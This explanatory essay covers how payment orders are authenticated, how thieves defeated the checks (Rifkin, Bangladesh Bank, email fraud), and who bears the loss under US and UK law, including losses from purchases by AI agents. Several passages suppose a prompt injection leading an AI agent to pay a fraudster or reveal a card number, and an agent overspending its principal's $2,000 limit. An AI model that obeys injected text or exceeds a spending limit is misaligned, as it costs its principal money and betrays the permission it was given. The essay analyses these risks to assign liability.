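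SWIFT's 2008 product sheet, *Alliance RMA*, describes an optional version, RMA Plus, that can limit the permission to certain types of message. For example, a bank in London could accept account statements from a bank in New York but not payment orders. An MT 100, which is a payment order, would then be outside the permission even if its signature was genuine and no one had altered it.

This is a form of scope. Authentication establishes that New York sent the message, and RMA determines whether New York may send London that kind of message. The limits are rough, because a bank with permission to send payment orders can send one for $1,000 or $100 million, to any payee. The receiver also sets these limits, whereas in the monitor example the office manager sets the agent's spending limit. RMA protects London from messages it doesn't want, but London can't use it to check whether a customer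 in New York asked for the payment.

In August 2018 there were 2.7 million of these authorisations, according to Vergel de Dios. That is about 1.9 per cent of the number possible among 12,000 users, so by default most banks could not send payment orders to most others. But 61 per cent of the authorisations had carried no authenticated messages in the previous six months. Banks can keep unused permissions with little effort and easily forget them, but a thief who takes over a bank's connection to SWIFT, as happened at Bangladesh Bank in 2016, can use them all.

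### JPMorgan's customers

Banks have staff to look after private keys, but JPMorgan had more difficulty when it asked its corporate customers to sign their payment orders. *Portable Security Transaction Protocol* (Benson, 2007) explains why the bank, after five years of using public-key signatures, replaced them for customers who paid through a web browser. The division involved processed more than $3 trillion a day.

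The first problem was where to keep the private key. An intruder can copy a key from an ordinary file without the owner knowing. A smart card or USB token is harder to copy, but the customer can use it only on a computer with the right software. Benson describes a cash manager whose disk fails on the day a payment is due. The manager tries the card in another computer, but it doesn't work.

A card also did not guarantee that the customer had seen the payment. Once the customer has unlocked the card with a password, malicious software on the computer can secretly use it to produce valid signatures on orders that the customer never gave.

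Benson's other objection is that a signature alone doesn't prove when it was made, which matters in disputes over stolen keys. A judge should hold a customer to a payment signed before the customer reported the theft, but not to one signed afterwards. The two signatures look alike unless somebody trustworthy recorded the time. A timestamp service could do that, but the judge would then have to trust its operator.

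A later JPMorgan paper, *Interoperable Credentials Management for Wholesale Banking*, describes another problem with revocation. In Brazil's national system, employees could have their own certificates revoked, but an employer could not revoke an employee's certificate, even after discovering that the employee had a gambling problem. Banks had to build extra controls to compensate.

JPMorgan's replacement used a small device that displays a new password at short intervals. The customer types the password into the browser, and software binds it to the details of the payment. The device is not connected to the computer, so malware cannot obtain further passwords by itself, although it may misuse one the customer has just typed. The system also brought back a weakness of the MAC, because the server has a copy of each device's secret. Benson concedes that public-key signatures are better on this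 point in principle, but argues that this advantage is mostly illusory, since a dishonest timestamp operator could backdate a signature made with a stolen key.

Benson was comparing public-key signatures with an invention he and colleagues had applied to patent, so his assessment is not neutral. But the problems with copied keys and hidden signing do not depend on how good that invention is.

Even Benson preferred public-key signatures for payments that computers exchange without human involvement, because nobody would be there to copy a password from the device. The same is true when an AI agent pays while its principal is away. The agent also faces a version of the malware problem, since a prompt injection could lead it to sign an attacker's payment with its genuine key.

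## How was money stolen with payment orders that passed the checks?

A correct code or signature is evidence that a payment order came from someone with the right secret. Thieves have got past this check by learning the secret, taking over a computer that has it, or tricking the account holder into sending them the money.

### Rifkin and the daily codes

In October 1978 Stanley Rifkin stole $10.2 million from Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles by telephone. He was a computer consultant, and one of his clients serviced the bank's computers, so staff recognised him. According to *Nation*, a report in Time magazine the following month, he talked his way into the wire transfer room on 25 October and learned the secret codes for making transfers. Later that day he phoned the room, said he was Mike Hansen of the international division, gave the codes and asked for the money to be sent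 to an account at a New York bank.

The bank changed its codes every day so that old ones wouldn't work, but Rifkin used his within hours of getting them. The codes proved only that the caller knew them, and nobody seems to have checked whether the international division employed a Mike Hansen. The amount didn't stand out either, because the bank made about 1,500 transfers a day, worth up to $4 billion in total, or about $2.7 million each on a busy day.

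Rifkin spent about $8.1 million of the money on Soviet diamonds. He gave himself away by trying to sell some of them through a former business associate, who tipped off the FBI. The bank learned of the theft from the FBI eight days after it happened. Rifkin pleaded guilty and asked for probation so that he could teach bank officials how to prevent computer fraud. The judge sentenced him to eight years in prison, according to The Press' *Computer thief jailed* (1979).

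### Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept a dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent its payment orders over SWIFT. White and Lee, in *The Lazarus heist*, trace the 2016 theft to an email that reached several of the bank's employees in January 2015. Hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea had posed as a job seeker and invited the employees to download a CV that contained malware. At least one of them downloaded it. Over the following year, the hackers moved through the bank's network to the computers it used for SWIFT.

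From there they could pose as employees with permission to create and send payment orders. An FBI affidavit, released by the US Department of Justice, describes the orders as "authenticated messages sent from the victim bank's computer systems" that the bank had not authorised. The bank's own system authenticated whatever the hackers sent, so they didn't have to forge a code or copy a key.

The first order reached New York shortly before 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 February 2016, evening in Dhaka. Another 34 arrived over the next four hours, bringing the total to $951 million. The Fed rejected all 35 because they did not name the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again. This time the Fed's system automatically paid five, worth $101 million, according to *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation published in The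 Daily Star.

The Fed stopped the other 30 orders, largely by luck. The hackers had chosen a bank branch in Jupiter Street, Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker under US sanctions against Iran. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the Fed flagged the 30 orders for sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. In an internal document, Bangladesh Bank said the Fed stopped them because they lacked details of the beneficiaries.

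In March 2016, the New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* described the orders as "fully authenticated by the SWIFT messaging system". This was accurate, because the orders did come from Bangladesh Bank's system, which is what authentication showed.

But the Fed had other evidence that something was wrong. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none was to an individual. Now the Fed received 35 in a few hours, most of them to individuals, and then received them all again. These figures come from a source close to Bangladesh Bank, which was preparing a claim against the Fed. The Fed declined to comment on the usual number of payments. It typically checked for unusual payments the day after it received the orders. Its security officials had considered the risk of an attack through a foreign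 central bank's computers and judged it unlikely, according to The Star's *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyberattacks* (2016).

Fed staff were worried about 12 of the orders and sent Bangladesh Bank a query at the end of Thursday. By then the five payments had gone, and it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, the start of the Bangladeshi weekend. Nobody answered that query or a second one on Friday.

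The hackers had also interfered with the bank's records. Fortune's *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016) describes a program that could delete records of outgoing transfers, intercept confirmations and manipulate the printer that produced paper copies. The defence company BAE Systems found the program in an online collection of malware and had not examined the bank's machines, but the FBI affidavit also describes malware that tampered with confirmations and message records. When staff noticed on Friday morning that the printer had failed, they assumed it was an ordinary fault. After they got it working, it printed the Fed's messages.

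On Saturday the bank called a number on the Fed's website and reached no one. It also sent four emails and a fax. On Monday, with SWIFT working again, it sent orders to stop the payments. The Fed replied on Tuesday, according to Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, where $81 million had gone to four accounts in false names.

The remaining $20 million was bound for a foundation in Sri Lanka. An employee at a bank there noticed that the order said "Fundation", and the money came back. Most of the $81 million went through casinos in Manila, and Bangladesh Bank recovered $16 million of it from a man who organised gambling trips.

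### Tricking the payer

A thief who can persuade an account holder to send the money needs neither a code nor a computer inside the bank. Suppose the office manager gets an email that appears to come from the monitor shop and says that its bank details have changed. The manager pays the $1,950 bill into the new account. The company's bank receives a new, unaltered order from the right customer, who has every right to spend the money. The order fails only on intent, because the manager meant to pay the shop. (A prompt injection can do to an AI agent what this email does to the manager.)

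In the United States, this is called business email compromise. The fraudster takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier, a lawyer or the victim's boss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $3.05 billion in 2025, up from $2.77 billion the year before. There were 24,768 complaints, with an average loss of about $123,000 each.

British banks use a broader category, authorised push payment fraud, which covers all cases where a fraudster tricks someone into sending a payment. Losses in 2025 were £576.4 million, 19 per cent more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. The British and American figures aren't comparable, because the British total includes not only false invoices and fake bosses but also payments for goods that didn't exist and investments in fictitious funds, while the American figure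 depends on victims filing a complaint with the FBI.

These frauds often come to light only when the supplier asks for its money or the goods fail to arrive. Victims of investment fraud can take years to notice. If a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to a typical victim's chances, because the FBI received more than a million complaints that year. Even after money is frozen, the victim still has to get it back.

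### Calling back

In a call-back, the receiver calls the supposed sender on a number it already has on file and asks whether the order is genuine. If the receiver uses a number from the message instead, the fraudster may answer. If the wire room at Security Pacific had called the international division and asked for Mike Hansen, Rifkin would probably have failed.

The diamond sellers in Geneva received a message from a "Mr. Nelson" of Security Pacific confirming that the buyers could afford the stones. He later telephoned about the buyer's visit. After Rifkin's arrest, FBI agents were still trying to find out who Nelson was. An unsolicited confirmation is no more trustworthy than the order it supports, because a thief can send both.

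The Fed's queries to Bangladesh Bank failed because they went through a system that the hackers had sabotaged, and because the Fed did not hold the money while it waited for a reply. The Daily Star quotes Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, asking why the Fed had requested reconfirmation of the orders but paid five without it. After the theft, the Fed set up a 24-hour emergency line for about 250 account holders, and the two banks agreed on extra layers of authentication.

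The evidence that call-backs work comes mainly from individual cases. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon fell for a false email and sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The receiving bank had frozen that account a month earlier, after the FBI reported another fraud, and it asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the money. Asking worked in this case, but the receiving bank asked because it already had reason to suspect the account.

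If the company's bank rings the office manager about the $1,950, the manager will confirm the payment. To catch the fraud, somebody has to ring the shop on its old number and ask whether its account has changed.

Asking the customer to confirm a payment doesn't help when the customer means to pay the fraudster. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not know it was a fraud. Those victims would presumably have told a bank that the payments were genuine. The FBI estimates that warning the people it contacted saved about $226 million, although this depends on a guess at how much more they would have paid.

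Bank staff can sometimes spot such a fraud by talking to the customer in a branch, but a customer who pays through an app doesn't have that conversation. UK Finance describes two people who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A staff member called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in a van. Under the scheme that trains staff to do this, branches made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call.

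### A second approver

Many firms require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. This is a sensible defence against a dishonest employee, who then needs an accomplice, and it would have made Rifkin's theft by telephone harder. The case for it is based more on this reasoning than on measured results.

The value of a second approval depends on how independently the two people check. If each approver misses one false invoice in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same convincing email, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed, and the two together will still miss close to one in ten. The second approver should check something the first did not, such as the account details on an old invoice.

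The hackers who broke into Bangladesh Bank could impersonate employees who were authorized to create and send messages. If two employees approve payments from computers on the same network, a hacker who controls that network may be able to supply both approvals.

### Limits

A limit on payments can reduce losses even when the bank doesn't recognise a fraud. If an account can send no more than $5 million a day without a special procedure, a thief with valid codes can take at most $5 million a day before someone has to review the payments. But a limit on each payment is weak without a limit on the total, because a theft can be spread over many payments. The hackers split their $951 million into 35 orders, and victims of romance fraud in the UK make an average of 9.7 payments each.

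In the UK's open banking system, customers can let other companies start payments from their bank accounts. With a variable recurring payment, the customer sets limits in advance and the company can then take repeated payments within them. Open Banking (2026) reports less fraud on these than on single immediate payments. The limits may be part of the reason, but many variable recurring payments only move money between a customer's own accounts, which gives a thief little to gain.

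Smaller thefts can also add up. On British cards, the average loss from a fraudulent remote purchase fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to stronger checks on customers, including one-time passcodes. Over the same period, the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed, going from £432 million to £424 million. If thieves can take less from each victim, they may rob more people, so a limit that protects each customer well may barely reduce the bank's total losses.

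### Checking the payee's name

Banks traditionally sent money to an account number without comparing the payee's name with the name on the account. Under the UK's confirmation of payee system, the payer's bank compares the two names before sending the payment and warns the payer if they don't match. If the office manager types the shop's name with the fraudster's account number, the warning should appear.

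The check should help when a fraudster diverts money meant for someone else, and do little when the victim means to pay the fraudster. UK Finance's figures separate the two:

| Whom the victim meant to pay | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else, such as a supplier or the victim's own bank | £220.3 million | £139.3 million |
| The fraudster, for example for goods or an investment | £200.5 million | £437.2 million |

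Losses fell by 37 per cent for frauds that a name check could help prevent, and more than doubled for the rest. This would be expected if the check works and some fraudsters switched methods in response, but it doesn't prove either, because banks also added warnings and ran publicity campaigns over those years. UK Finance says the publicity and warnings probably explain the fall in losses from one large group of frauds, those by people posing as the police or the victim's bank.

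A name check would not have stopped the theft of the $81 million. The hackers' orders used the same false names as the accounts in Manila, so the names and account numbers would have matched. The check relies on the bank that opened the account to verify its customer's identity.

### Screening for unusual payments

Screening software compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour and holds any that look out of place. Credit card companies were already doing this in real time when the theft took place.

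If the Fed had held any payment from Bangladesh Bank to an individual until someone at the bank confirmed it by telephone, it would have held all four payments to Manila. Based on the figures from the source close to the bank, this simple rule would have held none of the 285 genuine orders in the previous eight months. But the rule is chosen with hindsight, and hackers who knew of it could have opened accounts in the names of companies.

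Most screening produces many more false alarms. If software at a bank with 1,500 transfers a day, as Security Pacific had, wrongly held 1 per cent of them, staff would have to make 15 calls a day, or 3,750 in a year of 250 working days. Even at $20 each, the calls would cost $75,000, which is well worth spending if thieves try one $10.2 million transfer that year. The harder problem is that an employee who has heard "yes, that's ours" thousands of times may no longer be paying attention when a call concerns a fraudulent transfer.

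The best evidence for holding suspicious payments is that a delay kept $850 million from the hackers. The Fed's sanctions check was designed for another purpose, but it held up the orders long enough for people to read them. Software is less likely to detect a fraud that starts small. UK Finance says investment frauds often begin with modest payments, so the later, larger ones no longer look unusual for that customer.

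### SWIFT's Customer Security Programme

SWIFT first responded to the theft by saying that hackers had not affected its network and that banks had to protect their own computers. It also issued a software update to help banks spot inconsistencies in their records. Bangladeshi police had found that the central bank lacked a firewall and connected its SWIFT computers through second-hand $10 switches. They blamed the bank, but also SWIFT for not pointing out the weaknesses.

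Later in 2016, SWIFT launched its Customer Security Programme, which sets security requirements for the computers that banks use to reach its network. For example, a bank must separate these computers from its general office network and require more than a password to log in. Each bank declares every year whether it complies, and its correspondent banks can ask to see the declaration before deciding how far to trust its messages.

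These requirements would have made it harder for the thieves to get from the false job application to Bangladesh Bank's payment terminals. It is much harder to tell how many thefts they have prevented, because banks declare which protections they have, not which attacks those protections stopped. A fall in thefts could also have other causes, such as better screening by the banks that receive the orders. A bank that meets every requirement will still send the office manager's $1,950 to the wrong account, because the order comes from its customer and not from someone who broke into its computers.

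## Who bears the loss when an instruction passes the checks but was not authorised?

In the United States, a bank that pays out a business customer's money on an unauthorised order normally has to refund it. The main exception is for orders that passed a security procedure, the method the bank and customer agreed on for verifying payment orders. The customer then usually bears the loss. Both rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted.

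### Article 4A, question by question

Suppose a thief steals the office manager's banking password and tells the company's bank to send $50,000 abroad. The bank pays, and the company wants its money back. Under section 4A-202, in the New York State Senate's text, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a court may have to answer four questions:

1. Did the company authorise the order? If it did, or if the law of agency binds it to what the sender did, the company bears the loss.
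2. If not, had the company and the bank agreed on a security procedure? Without one, the bank bears the loss.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? A judge considers the company's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
4. Did the bank follow the procedure in good faith, and respect any limits on payments that the company had given it in writing? The bank has to prove that it did.

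The company didn't authorise the $50,000 order, but the order counts as the company's if the bank succeeds on the last three questions. In effect, Article 4A lets the bank rely on evidence of who sent an order instead of evidence that the sender had permission. The drafters thought banks needed this rule because a bank acting on a message on a screen usually can't tell who is behind it.

Section 4A-203, which appears in the Code of Virginia as *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, gives the company one way to shift the loss back to the bank. The company must prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had ever entrusted with payments, or from anyone who had got into its systems or obtained the password from a source it controlled. Whether the company was careless does not matter. It can recover if it proves that the thief took the password from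 the bank, but it bears the loss if the thief took the password from the manager's computer, however well that computer was protected.

A bank can agree to bear more of the loss than the statute requires, but it generally can't use its terms and conditions to escape these rules.

### Three thefts

In May 2009, thieves took $588,851 from Patco, a small construction company in Maine, in six transfers over a week. They had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions. The bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, but nobody at the bank was reading the scores. The thieves' transfers scored between 563 and 790, while Patco's usual payments scored between 10 and 214.

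A high score triggered the security questions, but the bank had also set them to appear for any payment over $1, so Patco's staff typed the same answers every time they paid anyone. A program recording their keystrokes would soon have captured the answers. In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. The bank had blocked or recovered $243,407 of the money, leaving $345,444 in dispute. The court sent the case back for a decision on what duties, if any, Patco had, and suggested that the two sides settle.

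Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, lost $440,000 in March 2010. The thief used a virus to get an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer. The bank had offered dual control, under which a second employee must approve each order. Choice signed a waiver declining it, and declined again by email four months before the theft because one employee was often alone in the office.

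The Eighth Circuit relied on that refusal in deciding *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). The bank had offered a reasonable procedure and Choice had knowingly taken a riskier one, so Choice bore the loss. The court thought two employees were unlikely to fall for the same false email, but a thief who controls the office network, as at Bangladesh Bank, may not need to deceive them both.

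Choice had also emailed the bank to ask whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks, and the stolen money later went to Cyprus. The court treated the email as a question, not an instruction, partly because Choice dropped the matter when the bank said it couldn't block only foreign transfers. A firm written limit that the bank had accepted would have bound the bank. For example, if the monitor company's bank agrees to accept no more than $2,000 a day in orders from the AI agent and then pays $50,000, it can't rely on having checked the agent's credentials correctly.

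In January 2009, the controller of Experi-Metal, a Michigan metal company, followed a link in an email that appeared to be from its bank, Comerica, and typed in his login details and the code from his security device. Over the next six and a half hours, a thief sent 93 payment orders worth $1.9 million, most of them to places such as Russia and Estonia. To fund them, the thief moved $5 million out of an account that usually had a zero balance, and Comerica let it go overdrawn. The bank recovered all but $561,399.

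In *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* (2011), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the bank's security procedure reasonable and accepted that Comerica had followed it. But Comerica also had to prove good faith, which requires both honesty and fair dealing. It lost because it presented no usable evidence of how a bank dealing fairly would respond to such an attack, and its expert had no experience of online transfers. The judge was inclined to think that a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the transfers sooner.

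The Eighth Circuit took a narrower view of good faith in Choice's case. It held that when software applies the procedure and employees only route the payments, there is little discretion for a court to review. It accepted that staff had no reason to question a payment labelled "invoice:equipment" from a company that had little use for equipment, because a bank with 400,000 customers can't be expected to remember what each one does.

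These decisions depend heavily on what was normal for the customer. Patco paid its staff on Fridays, from the same office, and its largest payroll was $36,635. A company whose AI agent buys from dozens of suppliers at all hours has no such pattern at first, and 93 orders in a morning might be routine. Banks may respond by asking for a person to approve large orders from agents. A company that refused this in writing would be in much the same position as Choice.

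### When the customer is a consumer

Consumers get more protection under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from their accounts, including debit card payments. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and can disappear if the consumer fails to report unauthorised transfers on a bank statement for more than 60 days. The bank can't avoid a refund by showing that its security was reasonable.

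These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. If a father gives his daughter a debit card to spend $50 and she spends $500, he is liable for all of it, and for any further spending until he tells the bank that she may no longer use the card. But if a thief tricks him into handing over the card, the thief's transfers are unauthorised.

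It is unclear how this exception applies to AI agents. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The exception might still apply because the consumer gave the card to the company that runs the agent. Alternatively, the agent could count as the consumer's tool, like a banking app, which would mean the consumer made the transfer. On both readings, the consumer bears the loss when the agent overspends. The consumer has a better argument against bearing it if the bank issues a separate credential directly to the company that runs the agent, because the consumer may then never have handed anything over.

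The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers it largely settled that users, rather than their banks, are responsible for what happens after they share their credentials. That seems too confident, because the rule's examples are a family member and a co-worker, not an AI agent. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, describes Regulation E in *The payment infrastructure layer* as the point where consumer protection breaks down.

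Regulation Z limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. It also lets the consumer dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant, not the card issuer, usually pays for these disputes, and that a consumer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to say that the goods weren't delivered as agreed.

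### Philipp v Barclays and British reimbursement

In 2018 fraudsters persuaded a British couple to send £700,000 from the wife's Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She sued the bank for carrying out her instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must make a payment its customer has clearly authorised and has no general duty to question it. The court let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

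The court treated instructions from a customer's agent differently. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent is cheating the customer, it must check with the customer before paying, because an agent has no authority to defraud the principal. This rule grew out of cases about dishonest directors and employees. It might help a customer whose AI agent makes obviously strange payments to a fraudster, but a court would first have to decide whether software can be an agent in this sense.

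Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The scheme covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. A firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. The scheme excludes ordinary disputes with genuine shops. It also excludes payments abroad, so it would not have helped the Philipps.

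The scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived the customer. If a prompt injection causes the customer's AI agent to send the payment, the customer may have had no contact with the fraudster, and a bank could argue that the scheme doesn't apply. The customer could reply that, in that case, nobody authorised the payment, which would bring in the separate, older British rules on refunds for unauthorised payments.

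### Actual authority, apparent authority and electronic agents

Payment law determines whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. Whether the company owes the shop for the monitors is a contract question, for which the law of agency matters more.

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted, in words or by implication. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads other people to believe. Suppose an employee has bought equipment from the same shop for years, and the company privately cuts the employee's limit to $2,000. If the employee then orders $5,000 worth of monitors, the company has to pay, because its past conduct gave the shop good reason to think the order was allowed. A stranger who claims to buy for the company has no apparent authority, because the company has done nothing to support the claim.

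These rules developed for people and organisations, which can agree to act for someone and can be sued. American law on electronic contracts instead starts from the idea that software is a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or looked at the terms. The office manager therefore can't get out of the order just by saying that nobody at the company saw it.

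Section 14 does not establish whose order it was, so the shop has to connect the agent to the company, for example by showing that the agent used the company's account. Once it has done so, the Act's official comments treat the user of a program as responsible for what the program does.

The two approaches could lead to different results when an agent exceeds its limits. If the agent is treated as a tool, a $5,000 order binds the company just as if the manager had typed the wrong number. If the agent is treated more like an employee, the order binds the company only if the company gave the shop reason to believe that the agent was allowed to spend $5,000. The tool approach made sense for programs that reordered stock when it ran low, but it is less convincing for an agent that chooses shops and interprets the manager's instructions. However, treating the agent as an employee would give the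 company a defence that an ordinary shop could not anticipate.

Under the Act, a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website can sometimes cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct it. This rule protects people from their own errors when they deal with someone else's software, but it doesn't protect a manager whose own agent orders 100 instead of 10.

### The monitor order, gone wrong in three ways

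Suppose first that the agent overspends and buys the ten monitors for $2,400. The shop never saw the $2,000 limit and received the order through the company's account, so the company probably has to pay. It can't expect a refund from its bank either, unless it had also given the bank the limit. Whether it can claim the extra $400 from the agent's provider will depend on their contract. The cheapest solution may be to return the monitors. A consumer in the same position would have difficulty even calling the payment unauthorised under Regulation E, because they received the benefit of it.

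In the second version, a prompt injection causes the agent to send $1,950 to a fake shop. The company owes the fraudster nothing, but the money has gone. The bank received the order from software the company had given access to, and the order passed the agreed procedure. The company could try to shift the loss to the bank under section 4A-203, but it would have to show that the fraud didn't involve access to its own systems, and the agent is arguably one of those systems. So the company will usually bear the loss, unless it can recover from the provider or show that the bank ignored obvious warnings.

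An American consumer's liability could depend on whether the injected text makes the agent pay the fraudster or reveal the card number. If the agent makes the payment, it uses a card that the consumer gave it, so the consumer may well bear the loss. If the agent reveals the number and the fraudster then uses it, the payment looks like ordinary card theft, for which the consumer's liability is limited. It is hard to see why the same deception should have such different results.

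In the third version, a stranger claims that their software is the company's agent and uses it to order ten monitors on credit for delivery to another address. The company gave no permission and did nothing to make the claim believable, so it owes nothing and the shop bears the loss. If the stranger instead pays from the company's bank account with a stolen password, the case is much like Patco's, and the result depends on the bank's procedure and on where the stranger got the password.

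### Who should pay?

The dispute-handling company Chargeflow (2026) reported that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK in November 2026 dealt specifically with purchases by AI agents, and expected the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first. The best-known lawsuits over shopping agents concern a website's right to exclude them, not who pays for a bad purchase. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Bank Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, questioned in June 2026 whether the law was ready for agents' payments that go wrong.

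Card networks have moved faster. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user set, and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a provider from network fines, but a user can still sue it for exceeding the permission they gave. Suresh, who leads work on agentic commerce at the payments company Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have frameworks for agents, but that who bears a disputed loss remains largely undecided.

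The case for leaving losses with users is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and benefit from its convenience. If somebody else paid for every disappointing purchase, users would have little reason to give clear instructions. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight that meets all the user's stated limits but has a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could have mentioned connection times, but few people would think to, and a competent travel agent would allow enough time without being told.

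Users can also do little to prevent faults in the software. Under Article 4A, a company is expected to supervise its employees and protect its passwords, but it can't retrain an AI model that it rents. Suppose a flaw makes an agent overspend by $400 on one order in a thousand. Over a million orders, users lose $400,000, but none of them loses enough to justify a lawsuit. The provider could fix the flaw once for everyone, and has much more reason to do so if it bears the $400,000.

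This is a strong argument for making providers pay when an agent breaks a limit the user clearly set. It is weaker when the instruction left a gap, because the provider would then be insuring users against changing their minds. The provider could ask for approval before every purchase, but Goodwin observes that this would make the product less attractive.

Merchants already bear much of the cost of card disputes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that dissatisfied users will return purchases or seek chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment. A shop can reduce these losses by showing its terms clearly and accepting returns. But it can't enforce a spending limit it has never seen, and a small shop has little power to make a large AI company accept the risk by contract.

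Banks can spread losses over many customers and can screen payments for fraud. Article 4A makes banks responsible for offering reasonable security, on the grounds that they choose the procedures and are best able to judge them. The British scheme goes further and charges half the loss to the bank that received the money, which may have opened the account for the fraudster. It is too early to say how much fraud the scheme prevents. Losses still rose in 2025, its first full year, but they might have risen more without it.

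These arguments for bank liability are strongest when someone impersonates the customer or sends money to a suspicious account. They have little force when an agent buys the wrong monitors from a genuine shop, because the bank sees only the amount and the payee. If banks had to refund such purchases, they might forbid customers to use their cards with agents. Goodwin mentions such a ban as a way for banks to limit their exposure.

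The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, argues in *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* that clear liability rules helped electronic payments grow and would do the same for AI agents. This is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't favour any particular one. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, wants Congress to keep existing protections and refuse industry requests for safe harbours, which it warns would shift the cost of misconduct from companies to the people they hurt.

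A reasonable division would make providers bear losses from breaches of recorded limits, make users bear losses from gaps in their instructions, and keep the existing protections against impersonation. Losses are harder to assign when an agent is tricked, because the user, the provider and the bank may each have missed a chance to stop the payment. Any such division also requires evidence of what the user asked for, and payment companies have designed signed mandates for agents partly to provide it.

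## Why do passwords and access tokens prove too little when an AI agent uses them?

Many AI agents access shops and banks with credentials designed for people or ordinary software. These credentials give the receiver little evidence of what the principal asked for, and often don't show that an agent was involved.

### Four ways into an account

Suppose the office manager has an account at the monitor shop, with the company's card on file. An agent could use this account in several ways.

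The agent could work in the manager's own browser. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a random string called a session cookie, which the browser sends back with every request so that the user doesn't have to log in again on each page. An agent that controls the browser sends the same cookie and clicks the same buttons as the manager would.

The manager could also give the agent the password. The shop then sees a correct login, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer. If the shop emails a one-time code as an extra check, an agent that can read the manager's email can enter the code too.

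Some shops have an API, which lets other companies' programs place orders without using the web pages. A program typically identifies itself by sending an API key, a long secret string, with each request. The key usually stays the same until someone replaces it, and the shop cannot tell apart programs that use the same key.

An access token is the safest of these methods. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the agent's app sends the manager to the shop's login page. The manager logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the shop issues a token to the app. The agent never learns the password, and the manager can later revoke the token without changing anything else.

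| What the agent uses | What the shop can tell |
|---|---|
| The manager's browser | Someone is using a session that began with a correct login |
| The manager's password | Someone knows the password |
| An API key | Some program has the company's key |
| An access token | An app has a token that lets it place orders on the account |

The $2,000 limit isn't in this table. A typical permission covers placing orders in general, so the shop would accept an order for a hundred monitors as readily as one for ten.

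*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a sign-in standards body, finds that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Difficulties begin when an agent deals with outsiders, as the manager's agent does with the shop. Even the app's name may prove little, because the Model Context Protocol, a popular way to connect AI models to outside tools, has let any program register itself and collect credentials with no link to a real developer or company.

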